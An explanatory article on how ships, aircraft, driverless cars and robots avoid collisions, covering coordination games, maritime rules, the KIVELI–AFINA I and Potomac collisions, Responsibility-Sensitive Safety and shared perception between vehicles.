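# How autonomous agents avoid conflict: shared perception, compatible strategies and timing

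## Why is avoiding a collision a problem of coordination?

Collision avoidance is the task of keeping moving agents apart. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a ship, an aircraft, a drone, a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a computer program. Agents are autonomous when each decides independently, so a ship steered by its crew is as autonomous as one steered by a computer. Two agents are in conflict if they will collide, or claim the same space or resource at once, unless one changes its plan. A manoeuvre is the change of course, speed or height that removes the conflict.

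Avoiding another ship is harder than avoiding a rock because the other ship can also turn. If two ships meet head-on in open water, they pass safely when both turn right or both turn left. If one turns right and the other turns left, they steer into the same stretch of water and collide. For each crew, the safety of a turn therefore depends on what the other crew is deciding at about the same moment.

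### Two ships head-on

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Game theorists describe a meeting like this with a table of payoffs, which are numbers for how good each result is for each agent. Suppose a safe pass is worth 0 to each ship and a collision is worth −100. The first number in each cell is ship A's payoff, and the second is ship B's.

| | B turns right | B turns left |
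|---|---|---|
| **A turns right** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **A turns left** | −100, −100 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. "Both turn right" is an equilibrium because either ship's payoff would fall from 0 to −100 if it alone switched to the left, and "both turn left" is an equilibrium for the same reason. A coordination game is a situation like this one, with several equilibria and bad results for agents whose choices do not fit together.

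The two ships have identical payoffs in every cell of the table, and both captains want to avoid a collision. Their shared interest isn't enough to prevent one, because nothing in the table gives either captain a reason to choose right over left.

If each captain tosses a fair coin to choose a direction, they both turn right a quarter of the time, both turn left a quarter of the time, and collide the other half. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, despite this bad result. When one captain tosses a fair coin, the other gets −50 on average by turning either right or left, so neither captain can gain by changing strategy alone.

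Pedestrians in a corridor play a milder version of this game, and Yanagisawa (2017), in *Coordination game in bidirectional flow*, wrote down the general formula. If one walker swerves right with probability *p* and the other with probability *r*, they choose compatible sides with probability

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

Two walkers who each go right nine times in ten avoid each other 82% of the time, a rate far too low for shipping. If one of them chooses at random (*r* = 1/2), the formula gives a success rate of one half, however consistent the other is.

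Yanagisawa also ran the game as a simulation, with particles moving both ways along a closed track. All of them began with a strong preference for the right. Each successful pass reinforced the preference for the side that had worked, and preferences faded with time. When they faded slowly and the particles met often enough, the shared preference survived and nearly every pass succeeded. When they faded quickly, the particles came to choose at random, and on crowded tracks traffic flowed roughly as it would if half of all attempted passes failed. Particles that failed to pass stayed where they were for one time step and then tried again, which ships closing at twenty-odd knots usually cannot do.

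Trained people can also do about as well as if they had tossed a coin. In *The Collision Regulations in Question*, J. F. Kemp, a master mariner at the City of London Polytechnic, described experiments in simulated fog in which experienced mariners met a ship on a nearly opposite course that would pass close by on their right-hand side. He reported that almost exactly half turned to starboard (right) and half to port (left). Two such mariners, each deciding alone, would turn in clashing directions in about half of their encounters. Kemp attributed the split to mariners generally being comfortable turning to starboard, except when the turn takes them across the bows of an approaching ship. They therefore had a sensible reason to turn either way.

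### Two ships crossing

When the ships approach at right angles, or two robots reach a doorway wide enough for one, turning the same way no longer solves the problem. One agent has to go and the other has to yield, and each would rather go. Suppose that when one goes and the other yields, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both go, they collide and get −100 each. If both yield, they get −1 each, because both have lost time and the conflict is still there.

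| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

This is again a coordination game, with two equilibria in which one agent goes and the other yields. But now the agents prefer different equilibria, and both equilibria require them to behave differently. This is difficult for two identical robots running the same program, because they have no way to tell which of them is A.

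Agents in that position can still choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent goes. The average payoffs are then:

- for going: −100*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 101*q*
- for yielding: 0 × *q* − (1 − *q*) = *q* − 1

If one of these were larger, the agent would pick it every time. It will randomise only when they are equal, which happens when 102*q* = 2, so *q* = 1/51. When both agents go with probability 1/51, neither gains by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium in which both agents follow the same strategy.

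Both agents then go, and collide, in about 0.04% of encounters (1/51 × 1/51). Exactly one goes in about 4%, and both wait in the remaining 96%. Each agent's average payoff is about −0.98, hardly better than if both always waited. A rule that named one agent to go first would give that agent 1 and the other 0.

A larger penalty for collision makes the standstill worse. If the penalty is *C* instead of 100, the same algebra gives *q* = 2/(*C* + 2). With a penalty of 1,000, each agent goes once in 501 encounters, and both wait 99.6% of the time. Agents that are cautious but uncoordinated avoid collisions almost solely by stopping traffic. A lasting standstill in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed is called a deadlock.

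Nor does waiting make the danger vanish. Suppose that two agents who have both waited simply try again, with the same probabilities as before. They would need about 26 attempts on average before anyone moved, and roughly one encounter in a hundred would eventually end in a collision. (Agents who knew they would get another attempt might well choose other probabilities, so this is arithmetic about a fixed habit and no longer an equilibrium.)

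The crossing game resembles Chicken, a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. In both games, the best outcome for an agent is to go while the other yields, and the worst is a crash. But both swerving is the second-best outcome for each driver in Chicken, because nobody is hurt and neither loses face alone, whereas both yielding is the second-worst outcome in the crossing game, where an agent that has decided to yield wants the other to go.

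Suppose a driver in Chicken gets 1 for driving straight while the other swerves, 0 when both swerve, −1 for swerving alone and −100 for a crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight 1% of the time, and both swerve 98% of the time. This is nearly the same behaviour as at the crossing, but here it gives both drivers their second-best result almost every time. Giving way when in doubt is therefore a good rule for a driver playing Chicken but a poor one for two robots at a door.

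The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) assign roles to ships at a crossing, so the ships do not have to randomise. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) models these regulations as a game and describes the two roles that apply in good visibility. The give-way vessel must alter course visibly enough to remove the risk, and the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed. At a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way. This rule selects one of the two equilibria in the table based on the ships' relative positions, which both crews can see.

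According to the same paper, the COLREGs explicitly address only encounters between two ships. A ship between two others may have to hold its course for one and change it for the other.

### Cannell's game of co-ordination

Ships' encounters have been treated as coordination problems since at least 1981, when Cannell published *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*. Cannell began by complaining that the debate over the collision regulations consisted of subjective arguments from personal experience and very general mathematical analyses, "without any generally accepted criteria by which to judge them". Cannell wanted a formal statement of the criteria that a successful rule of the road must meet and the practical difficulties it faces, and thought the regulations then in force had several logical inconsistencies.

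The game came from earlier work on coordination and conflict, which Cannell cited alongside papers on ship manoeuvres. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked how people manage to make matching choices without talking. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described regular solutions to recurring coordination problems. Cannell also cited three works by P. G. Bennett on hypergames, which are games whose players understand the game differently.

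Fifteen years later, Perkins and Redfern (1996) considered the question for machines in *Requirements for Coordination and the Application of an Automatic Collision Avoidance System*. They cited Cannell and examined the principle of complementary action, roughly the idea that two ships' manoeuvres should help each other, and the part coordination plays in achieving it. They concluded that an automatic collision avoidance system was incompatible with the regulations of the time and with how courts applied them, and suggested that such a system would need its own discrete rule base. The regulations placed a responsibility on the mariner, whose judgement is hard to turn into a program that another program can predict.

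### Perception, strategy and timing

In the payoff tables, both agents know that they are in a conflict and which kind it is, and they choose once, at the same instant. Real agents have to establish these conditions themselves. They need a similar picture of the risk (perception), compatible manoeuvres (strategy), and action at compatible times (timing). Separating these requirements helps with analysis, but an actual accident may involve failures in more than one.

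Kemp described a failure of perception between two ships under human command. The ships approach on nearly opposite courses and, if neither turns, will pass close by, starboard side to starboard side. The officer on one ship thinks there is a risk of collision and turns to starboard, as the rules for a head-on meeting require. The officer on the other thinks the pass is safe and turns to port to gain more room. The two turns cancel each other. Kemp, writing in 1979, two years after the present regulations came into force, said that most past collisions had grown out of meetings with this geometry, and thought the rules were probably defective if both readings could be legitimate. Each officer acts correctly given what he or she believes. An agreement about which way to turn in a conflict would not prevent the collision, because only one of them thinks there is a conflict.

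*Marine and Air Traffic Control*, a forum note in the *Journal of Navigation*, gives a related reason why Calvert and Hollingdale's earlier mathematical scheme for ships failed. Without communication, the scheme perhaps could not handle narrow misses that could lead to "mutually cancelling manoeuvres".

The well-documented collision between the bulk carriers KIVELI and AFINA I illustrates the role of strategy. The ships approached each other before dawn on 13 March 2021, in good visibility off the south coast of Greece, with human officers in charge on both bridges. The trial judge, Mr Justice Bryan (2025), set out the approach minute by minute in *Monford Management Limited (The Owners of the KIVELI) v Afina Navigation Limited*. At 05:39 the ships were 8.7 nautical miles apart, on headings seven degrees from exactly opposite. AFINA I's equipment predicted a closest point of approach of about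 400 metres, meaning the closest the ships would come if neither manoeuvred.

KIVELI's officer was prepared to pass starboard to starboard, at what he later said was 200 metres, and made two small turns to port. AFINA I's officer expected KIVELI to turn to starboard so that the ships would pass port to port. At 05:55:45 AFINA I began a series of turns to starboard to bring that about, which cut the predicted gap from about 480 metres to under 20. At 05:59:40 KIVELI's officer turned hard to port and announced it by radio. The immediate reply was "no port side, no port side". At 06:01 KIVELI's bow struck AFINA I's side at a right angle and stuck there, locking the ships together for 20 days.

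The ships could have passed each other on either side if both had chosen the same one. Reconstructions before the court showed that KIVELI would have cleared AFINA I by about 66 metres by holding course, and by about 185 metres by turning to starboard at 06:00. Perception also failed. Bryan found that KIVELI's officer was not keeping a proper look-out and did not recognise the risk until very late. But by the last minute and a half, both officers knew about the danger and were speaking to each other, and their manoeuvres still clashed.

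The owners disagreed afterwards about which rule had applied. AFINA I's owners called it a head-on meeting, in which both ships must turn to starboard. KIVELI's called it a crossing, in which AFINA I had to give way. According to the official summary, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Monford Management Limited v Afina Navigation Limited*, the judge held that from 05:39 the ships were on nearly reciprocal courses and the meeting was head-on. He put 80% of the fault on KIVELI and 20% on AFINA I. KIVELI's owners took the case to the Court of Appeal (2026) and lost. *Kiveli collision with Afina I*, a commentary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that the appeal judges held that once the head-on rule applies, it continues to apply until the risk of collision has passed. The ruling is sound from the standpoint of coordination, because if the rule could lapse halfway through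 an approach, two crews might switch to different rules at different moments.

Agents that perceive the same risk and have compatible strategies can still come into conflict because of timing. Suppose the officers of two ships on crossing courses agree about the risk of collision and about which ship should give way and which should stand on. The give-way officer plans to turn to starboard, behind the other ship, when the two are two miles apart. At three miles, the stand-on officer has seen no turn, concludes that none is coming, and turns to port to get clear. The give-way ship then makes its planned turn. Either turn alone would have removed the conflict, but together they leave the ships converging on a new point.

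The stand-on officer in this example has to judge when waiting has gone on too long, because the COLREGs require a stand-on vessel to manoeuvre if the give-way vessel does not do enough. Taylor (1990), in *Uncertainity in Collision Avoidance Manoeuvring*, built a probability model of this kind of encounter, in which nobody can be sure at what range the give-way ship will act.

Crews who share training and habits can guess what another crew sees, what it plans to do and how long it will wait before acting. Those guesses are less reliable when autonomous and conventional ships sail together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships in mixed navigation*, expect this mix to last for some time. They warn that existing methods resolve each encounter independently, so differences in decision-making logic leave the ships' actions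 uncoordinated. *A collaborative collision avoidance strategy for autonomous ships under mixed scenarios* adds differences in how the decision makers perceive the scene. Officers have usually sorted out such differences by radio. That paper proposes a network to work out which ships need to cooperate and when they should start.

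## How do agents come to see the same risk?

An agent judges danger by measuring another agent's position and motion, then predicting how close the two will come if neither changes course or speed. It compares that distance with the smallest it will accept. Two agents can differ at any of these steps. In the head-on meeting that Kemp described, one officer saw a risk and the other saw a safe pass, and that difference was enough to make their turns cancel out.

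### The closest point of approach

The usual measure of collision risk is the closest point of approach, given as a distance and the time until the agents reach it. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and **v** its relative velocity. If two ships head straight at each other at 15 knots each, their relative speed is 30 knots.

If neither manoeuvres, the other ship will be at **r** + **v***t* after a time *t*. The square of its distance is then

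|**r**|² + 2*t*(**r**·**v**) + *t*²|**v**|²,

where **r**·**v** means multiplying the matching components of the two vectors and adding the results. The distance is smallest when the slope of this expression, 2(**r**·**v**) + 2*t*|**v**|², is zero. This gives

*t* = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|² and *d* = |**r** + **v***t*|.

A negative *t* means that the closest approach is already in the past.

Suppose ships A and B are on exactly opposite courses at 15 knots each, and A's officer finds B 6 nautical miles ahead and half a mile to the right. Then **r** = (6, 0.5) and **v** = (−30, 0). **r**·**v** is −180 and |**v**|² is 900, so *t* is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. B will then be at (0, 0.5), half a mile off A's right-hand side.

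The formula doesn't determine whether half a mile is dangerous. An officer who wants at least 1 mile between ships sees a conflict, while one who accepts 0.3 miles does not. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and each may have good reasons for their limit, since a loaded tanker needs more room to turn than a small ferry does.

Measurement errors can also put two agents on opposite sides of the same threshold. The table shows what A's officer would predict after misjudging B's heading by a few degrees, with everything else correct. The prediction depends on the direction of the error.

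| Error in B's heading | Predicted closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| 2° | 0.40 or 0.60 |
| 4° | 0.29 or 0.71 |
| 10° | 0.02 or 1.02 |

A 4° error is enough to bring the predicted pass below the 0.3-mile threshold. A 10° error can change the prediction to a near-certain collision or to a pass wide enough for even the officer who wants a mile. The effect is proportional to range, so a 4° error moves the prediction by about 390 metres at 6 miles and about 130 metres at 2 miles. Waiting therefore tends to bring the two ships' predictions closer together, but at 2 miles these ships have only four minutes left.

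By the same arithmetic, if the KIVELI and AFINA I were travelling at roughly equal speeds, an error of three degrees in one heading would have covered the whole 400-metre gap that AFINA I's equipment predicted when the ships were 8.7 miles apart. At that range, neither officer could have been very sure that the ships would clear each other, or on which side.

When *d* is zero, **r** and **v** lie along the same line, so the other agent stays in exactly the same direction as it gets closer. Ships' officers therefore treat a steady compass bearing on an approaching ship as a warning of collision. Someone who only glances out of the window can easily miss the danger, because people notice movement far better than a still light.

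### A common definition for cars

Cars follow each other at distances of tens of metres, where a threshold has to allow for reaction times and braking. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a common definition called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a developer of self-driving systems, doubted that test driving could ever establish safety. They estimated that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

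RSS aims to guarantee that a self-driving car will not *cause* an accident, so long as other road users stay within stated limits. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, because a car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS turns five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into mathematics.

For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

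*d*min = *v*r*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*r + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*f²/2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* before it reacts, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. The formula describes a bad moment: the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car is still speeding up when this happens, and then brakes only as hard as it can guarantee.

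For example, two cars might each be travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared.

| | Reaction time 0.5 s | Reaction time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before braking | 10.25 m | 21 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 55.1 m | 60.5 m |
| Less front car's travel while braking | 25 m | 25 m |
| **Smallest safe gap** | **40.4 m** | **56.5 m** |

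Two cars with these settings both classify gaps under 40 metres as dangerous and gaps over 57 metres as safe, but they classify the gaps in between differently. This does little harm when one car follows the other, because RSS makes the rear car responsible for the gap. It matters more in a merge, where a car set to half a second could pull in 50 metres ahead of a car set to one second. The merging car would classify the gap as safe, but the car behind would classify it as dangerous and brake.

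RSS also prescribes a "proper response" once a gap becomes dangerous. During the reaction time *ρ*, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a*. After that it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car doing this never hits the car in front. Each dangerous episode starts from a gap that was safe a moment earlier, and the response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again. A car can do the calculation for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the computation small in heavy traffic.

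Cars driving towards each other in one lane must both brake, so the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. With the numbers above and equal braking from both cars, this is about 131 metres for a half-second reaction and 163 for a full second. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, proves separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions. These proofs do not establish that a car following the rules meets its responsibilities. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, offers only an informal argument for that claim, because the principles of responsibility have no formal definition. It argues that such informal arguments are useful for explaining a car's behaviour to the public and for assigning liability.

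These proofs depend on the settings. Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 40.4 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The front car now stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the rear car hits it while still needing five metres to stop. A larger *B* protects against this but requires longer gaps. An infinite *B* assumes that every car ahead could stop instantly, and the half-second car would then need a gap of 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore thought that regulators should set the values, with different ones for human drivers, robots, wet roads and ice. All cars would then share the same assumptions, which the formula alone cannot ensure.

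Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how far a car could determine the right values. Weast worked at Intel, which was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, and the project aimed to improve the model as well as check it. Among the many difficulties they list, the car ahead may have better brakes or tyres than its maker fitted, and the car behind may have hot brakes, wet brakes or worn tread. Slopes reduce braking, and so do bends, because tyres that are holding a car in a turn have less grip left to stop it. Sensors also make errors, and no finite number of measurements can rule out a bad run of errors.

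They also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares only where they end up. Consider a car at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, behind a lorry at 20 that can brake at only 3. With a half-second reaction and no acceleration, the original formula gives a safe gap of 4.6 metres, because the car needs less distance than the lorry to brake to a stop. But the car is still going much faster than the lorry when it starts braking, and it would need a gap of 18.6 metres to avoid a collision before they stop. The corrected formula of Koopman and colleagues includes this case. The original proof excluded it by assuming that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. That is reasonable for cars in general, but it can fail when an engineer puts in measured values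 for two particular vehicles.

One way to handle unknown conditions is to divide the places and weather a car might meet into many small regions, called micro-operational design domains. Within a region such as flat, dry road, every setting has firm limits, so a proof of safety can hold. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in. This approach allows shorter gaps on dry roads while still accounting for ice. It also creates a new source of disagreement between cars, because one may classify the road as icy while the other classifies it as wet.

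### When each agent is playing a different game

A safety guarantee like that of RSS combines what the agent promises with what it assumes about everyone else. Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray (2019) argued in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* that asking for the promise without the assumptions is an ill-posed problem. They gave each car a profile (*A*, *G*), where *A* is the behaviour it expects from its surroundings and *G* is the behaviour it owes as long as those expectations hold. In their examples, cars work out compatible actions assuming that they know each other's priorities.

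Bennett's hypergames, which Cannell cited, model what happens when that knowledge is missing. In an ordinary game, all the players know the same set of players, choices and payoffs. A hypergame has a separate game for each player, containing the players, choices and payoffs as that player sees them. Each player picks a sensible move in its own game, but the actual outcome depends on all the moves together and may be one that no player had considered.

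Ships A and B from the earlier example show how this can go wrong. They are 6 miles apart and due to pass starboard to starboard at a distance of half a mile.

| | A's game | B's game |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted closest approach | 0.5 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Smallest acceptable distance | 1 mile | 0.3 miles |
| Kind of meeting | head-on, with risk of collision | an ordinary safe pass |
| What the other ship will do | turn to starboard | hold its course |
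| Sensible move | turn 14.5° to starboard | turn 5° to port for a little more room |

A turns 14.5° to starboard, which makes sense because the ships would pass port to port at about 1 mile if B did the same. B's turn makes sense because it would widen the pass from 0.5 miles to 0.76 if A held its course. If only one ship turned, they would still miss each other by at least a quarter of a mile. But if both make these turns at once, their calculated closest approach is less than three metres, a little over 12 minutes later.

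This is a numerical example of Kemp's failure. The two ships have the same measurements, so better radar would not help. They would need to agree on the threshold, or at least notice the disagreement in time. Real crews have those 12 minutes to notice that the other ship is behaving oddly, but a 5° turn is hard to see from 6 miles away, and each crew may interpret what it sees according to its own game.

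### Sharing what each vehicle can see

Cooperative perception addresses the part of the problem that arises when agents have different evidence. Vehicles send each other what their sensors detect, so a driverless car behind a parked lorry can learn about a cyclist whom only an oncoming car can see. A vehicle can send its raw sensor data, which takes a lot of radio capacity, or just a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A list is quick to send, but the receiver also gets any mistakes the sender made in compiling it.

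Because of delay, information about a car's position can be out of date by the time another vehicle uses it. A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 6 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the message includes the car's speed and the time of measurement, the receiver can estimate the car's current position, and the remaining error comes only from changes in speed. For a car braking at 8 metres per second squared, that error is about 0.4 metres after 0.3 seconds. The correction works only if the two vehicles' clocks agree, because a clock that is wrong by 0.3 seconds brings back the 6-metre error.

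Errors in the sender's estimate of its own position and heading also affect where the receiver places an object, because the sender measures the object's location relative to itself. If the sender's heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away will be placed nearly 0.9 metres too far to one side. With a further metre of error in the sender's own position, the cyclist may appear in the next lane, or appear twice, once from each vehicle's sensors.

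Such errors weaken the agreement that a common threshold is meant to provide. The car whose smallest safe gap is 40.4 metres might receive a message that a hidden vehicle is 45 metres ahead, with an error of up to 6 metres either way. The true gap would then be between 39 and 51 metres, so the car could not tell whether it was safe. If it braked anyway, it would behave as though its threshold were higher than the other cars'.

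Because a broken sensor or a malicious sender can produce false messages, an agent must decide how much confirmation to require before it acts. Suppose that each of two vehicles reports a non-existent object 1% of the time and misses a real one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either reports an object will brake needlessly about 2% of the time and miss 1% of real objects. A car that waits for both reports will brake needlessly only 0.01% of the time, but it will miss 19% of real objects. Two cars that receive identical messages could therefore see different risks if they require different amounts of confirmation. Deliberate lies are worse than independent errors, because an attacker who controls both senders can make their reports agree.

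A car can catch many false reports by checking them against its own sensors, but only reports about places it can already see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues relied on at least two independent sensing systems to detect any object. None of the receiving car's own sensors can detect the cyclist behind the lorry. Koopman and colleagues treated messages between vehicles as advisory information that might justify less cautious behaviour in the right conditions. A car might, for instance, follow more closely after being told that the vehicle ahead has weak brakes, which is when a false message would do the most damage.

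### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Human pilots were flying both aircraft, and a human controller in the airport tower was directing them. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed what each pilot and the controller could see and hear.

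The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published route. The airliner was approaching from the south towards runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which meant circling to the east and crossing the helicopter's route. Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet south of the Wilson Bridge that was "circling" to runway 33. The crew did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception.

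The airliner was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. Each would have looked like a point of light through night-vision goggles. The helicopter's instructor pilot answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for avoiding an aircraft he can see. The controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the airliner and had probably picked out the wrong light.

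Visual separation also removed the common threshold. The normal rules for that airspace would have required the aircraft to stay at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. With visual separation there was no minimum, and the pilot decided how far apart to stay.

The instructor had good reason to expect the jet on his right. Only 5–7% of arrivals from the south had used runway 33 in the previous year, and most of the lights he could see were heading for runway 1. But the jet was coming from his left, and in the last half-minute it was outside the 40-degree view of his goggles unless he turned his head. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported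 an aircraft in sight. Six seconds before impact, he asked the pilot flying to come left, adding "I think that's why he's asking". A move to the left would have taken them away from traffic for runway 1.

The airliner's crew had different information, which could also have reassured them. They could hear the controller ask the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and then approve visual separation, but they could not hear the replies, which were on another frequency. The controller never told them about the helicopter directly. The NTSB could not establish whether they took in these transmissions, but if they did, they could reasonably have concluded that the helicopter crew could see them and would keep clear. They were also busy lining up with the runway. The helicopter was a small shape among the city lights until about 10 seconds before the collision, and because the two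 aircraft were on a collision course, it hardly moved across their windscreen. They reacted about one second before impact.

This comes close to a hypergame between two crews, both of whom had grounds to think there was no conflict to resolve. Other gaps in what people knew made it worse. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the helicopter route's published height kept them clear of airliners. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) notes that the airline pilots' charts did not show the nearby helicopter routes. The helicopter's crew probably also thought they were lower than they were. Permitted errors in their altimeter system added up to about 100 feet. The ceiling on that stretch of the route was 200 feet, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet.

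The controller had the widest view, but his alarm was poor. His display began to flash a conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision, as he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The system shows the same alert for all three of its detection methods, so he had to work out for himself how serious this conflict was. The alarm was audible behind 18 of his transmissions in the half-hour before the accident. Its threshold was low enough to catch every conflict, so controllers were used to hearing it when nothing was wrong. According to research cited by the NTSB, 81–87% of alerts are nuisance alerts.

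The airliner's collision-avoidance equipment worked as designed. It announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, when the aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at 200 knots. The announcement did not include a direction, and the cockpit display could not show which way the helicopter was heading. At a higher altitude, the equipment would then have told the pilots to climb or descend, but it does not give those instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and the airliner was at about 450 feet. The airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic announcement alone. The US aviation regulator's guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and get their own aircraft to respond, which left the crew very little time to search a dark skyline.

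The helicopter had no built-in traffic alerts. Its crew carried tablets that could have shown the airliner and sounded a warning 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets could not receive the sound, and Army pilots told investigators that flying low on these routes was too demanding for them to watch the tablets.

Better sharing of positions would have given both crews more time. Many aircraft broadcast their own position about once a second, and ground stations can add the positions of aircraft they detect by other means. This is a simple form of cooperative perception. When the NTSB replayed recorded position data through a cockpit display designed to receive these broadcasts, it found that the airliner's crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the warning they got. At the time, no such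 display was approved for that type of airliner.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory then simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment, running each version at least 100 times with varied errors in the surveillance data. It counted a near miss whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Allowing the airliner's existing equipment to give climb and descend instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near miss by more than 65%. A newer system with the same 300-foot limit cut it by more than 90%. The simulations assumed that the pilots obeyed every instruction within five seconds. They covered only one encounter, so they cannot show how many unnecessary manoeuvres a lower limit would cause elsewhere.

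The NTSB placed the main blame on the Federal Aviation Administration for running a helicopter route so close to a landing path, and on an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing each other. The designers of the airliner's equipment had made it withhold instructions below a set height because aircraft waiting to take off kept triggering them in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of those false alarms can be filtered out, but nobody had lowered the height limit.

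## How can agents choose compatible manoeuvres without communicating?

Two crews who see the same risk still need to choose compatible manoeuvres. If they cannot talk in time, each has to infer the other's choice from something they share, such as an option that stands out to both, a habit both follow, or a signal both can observe. The rules that ships follow rely on all three.

### Focal points

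A focal point is an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. Any other station would have worked as well, but people already thought of Grand Central as a place to meet.

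In another of Schelling's informal experiments, two players each named heads or tails and won a prize if they matched. Of the 22 people in the first role, 16 chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 in the second. Paired at random, they would match 58% of the time, only a little more often than if they had tossed coins.

Focal points help much more when there are many options. Schelling also asked groups of three to put the letters A, B and C in the same order without conferring. Three people choosing randomly among the six possible orders would agree once in 36 attempts. But most players wrote ABC (9 of 12 in the first role, 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third), so groups made by randomly picking one player from each role would agree on ABC about 55% of the time.

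That would still be a terrible record for ships, and a head-on meeting offers only two directions. Which direction stands out also depends on the person. Turning right seems natural to people who drive on the right, but no direction stood out to Kemp's mariners, who split almost evenly.

### Conventions

A convention is a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem. In Lewis's account, almost everyone follows it because they expect others to and prefer to follow it as long as others do. A different regularity would also have worked if everyone had followed it, as driving on the left would work just as well as driving on the right. Lewis also required these facts to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

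In the head-on game, if the other ship turns right with probability *p*, turning right gives −100(1 − *p*) on average and turning left gives −100*p*. Turning right is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. But a convention can be worth following and still be unsafe. If only 60% of other ships turn right, a ship that turns right will collide in 40% of its meetings.

The crossing game requires far more trust, nearly all of it from the agent with priority. Given the break-even probability of 1/51 found earlier, that agent should go only if it is more than 98% sure that the other will yield. The agent without priority does better to yield if there is even a 2% chance that the other will go. A convention for crossings is therefore most likely to fail when the agent with priority is not sure enough to go, and both agents wait.

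Agents also cannot easily change a convention one at a time, because the first to switch will collide with those who have not. Sweden moved its road traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967.

### Signals and correlated equilibrium

In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann described how an outside signal can coordinate agents. A device picks a combination of choices at random and sends each agent only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best by following its part when the others follow theirs.

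A traffic light does this for the crossing game:

- An agent that sees green expects the other to yield. It gets 1 by going and −1 by waiting.
- An agent that sees red expects the other to go. It gets 0 by waiting and −100 by going.

Neither agent has a reason to disobey the light, so it works without enforcement. If each sees green half the time, each averages 0.5 per encounter, compared with about −0.98 when they randomise separately. Taking strict turns gives the same average. Together the agents get 1 per encounter, the most the payoff table allows.

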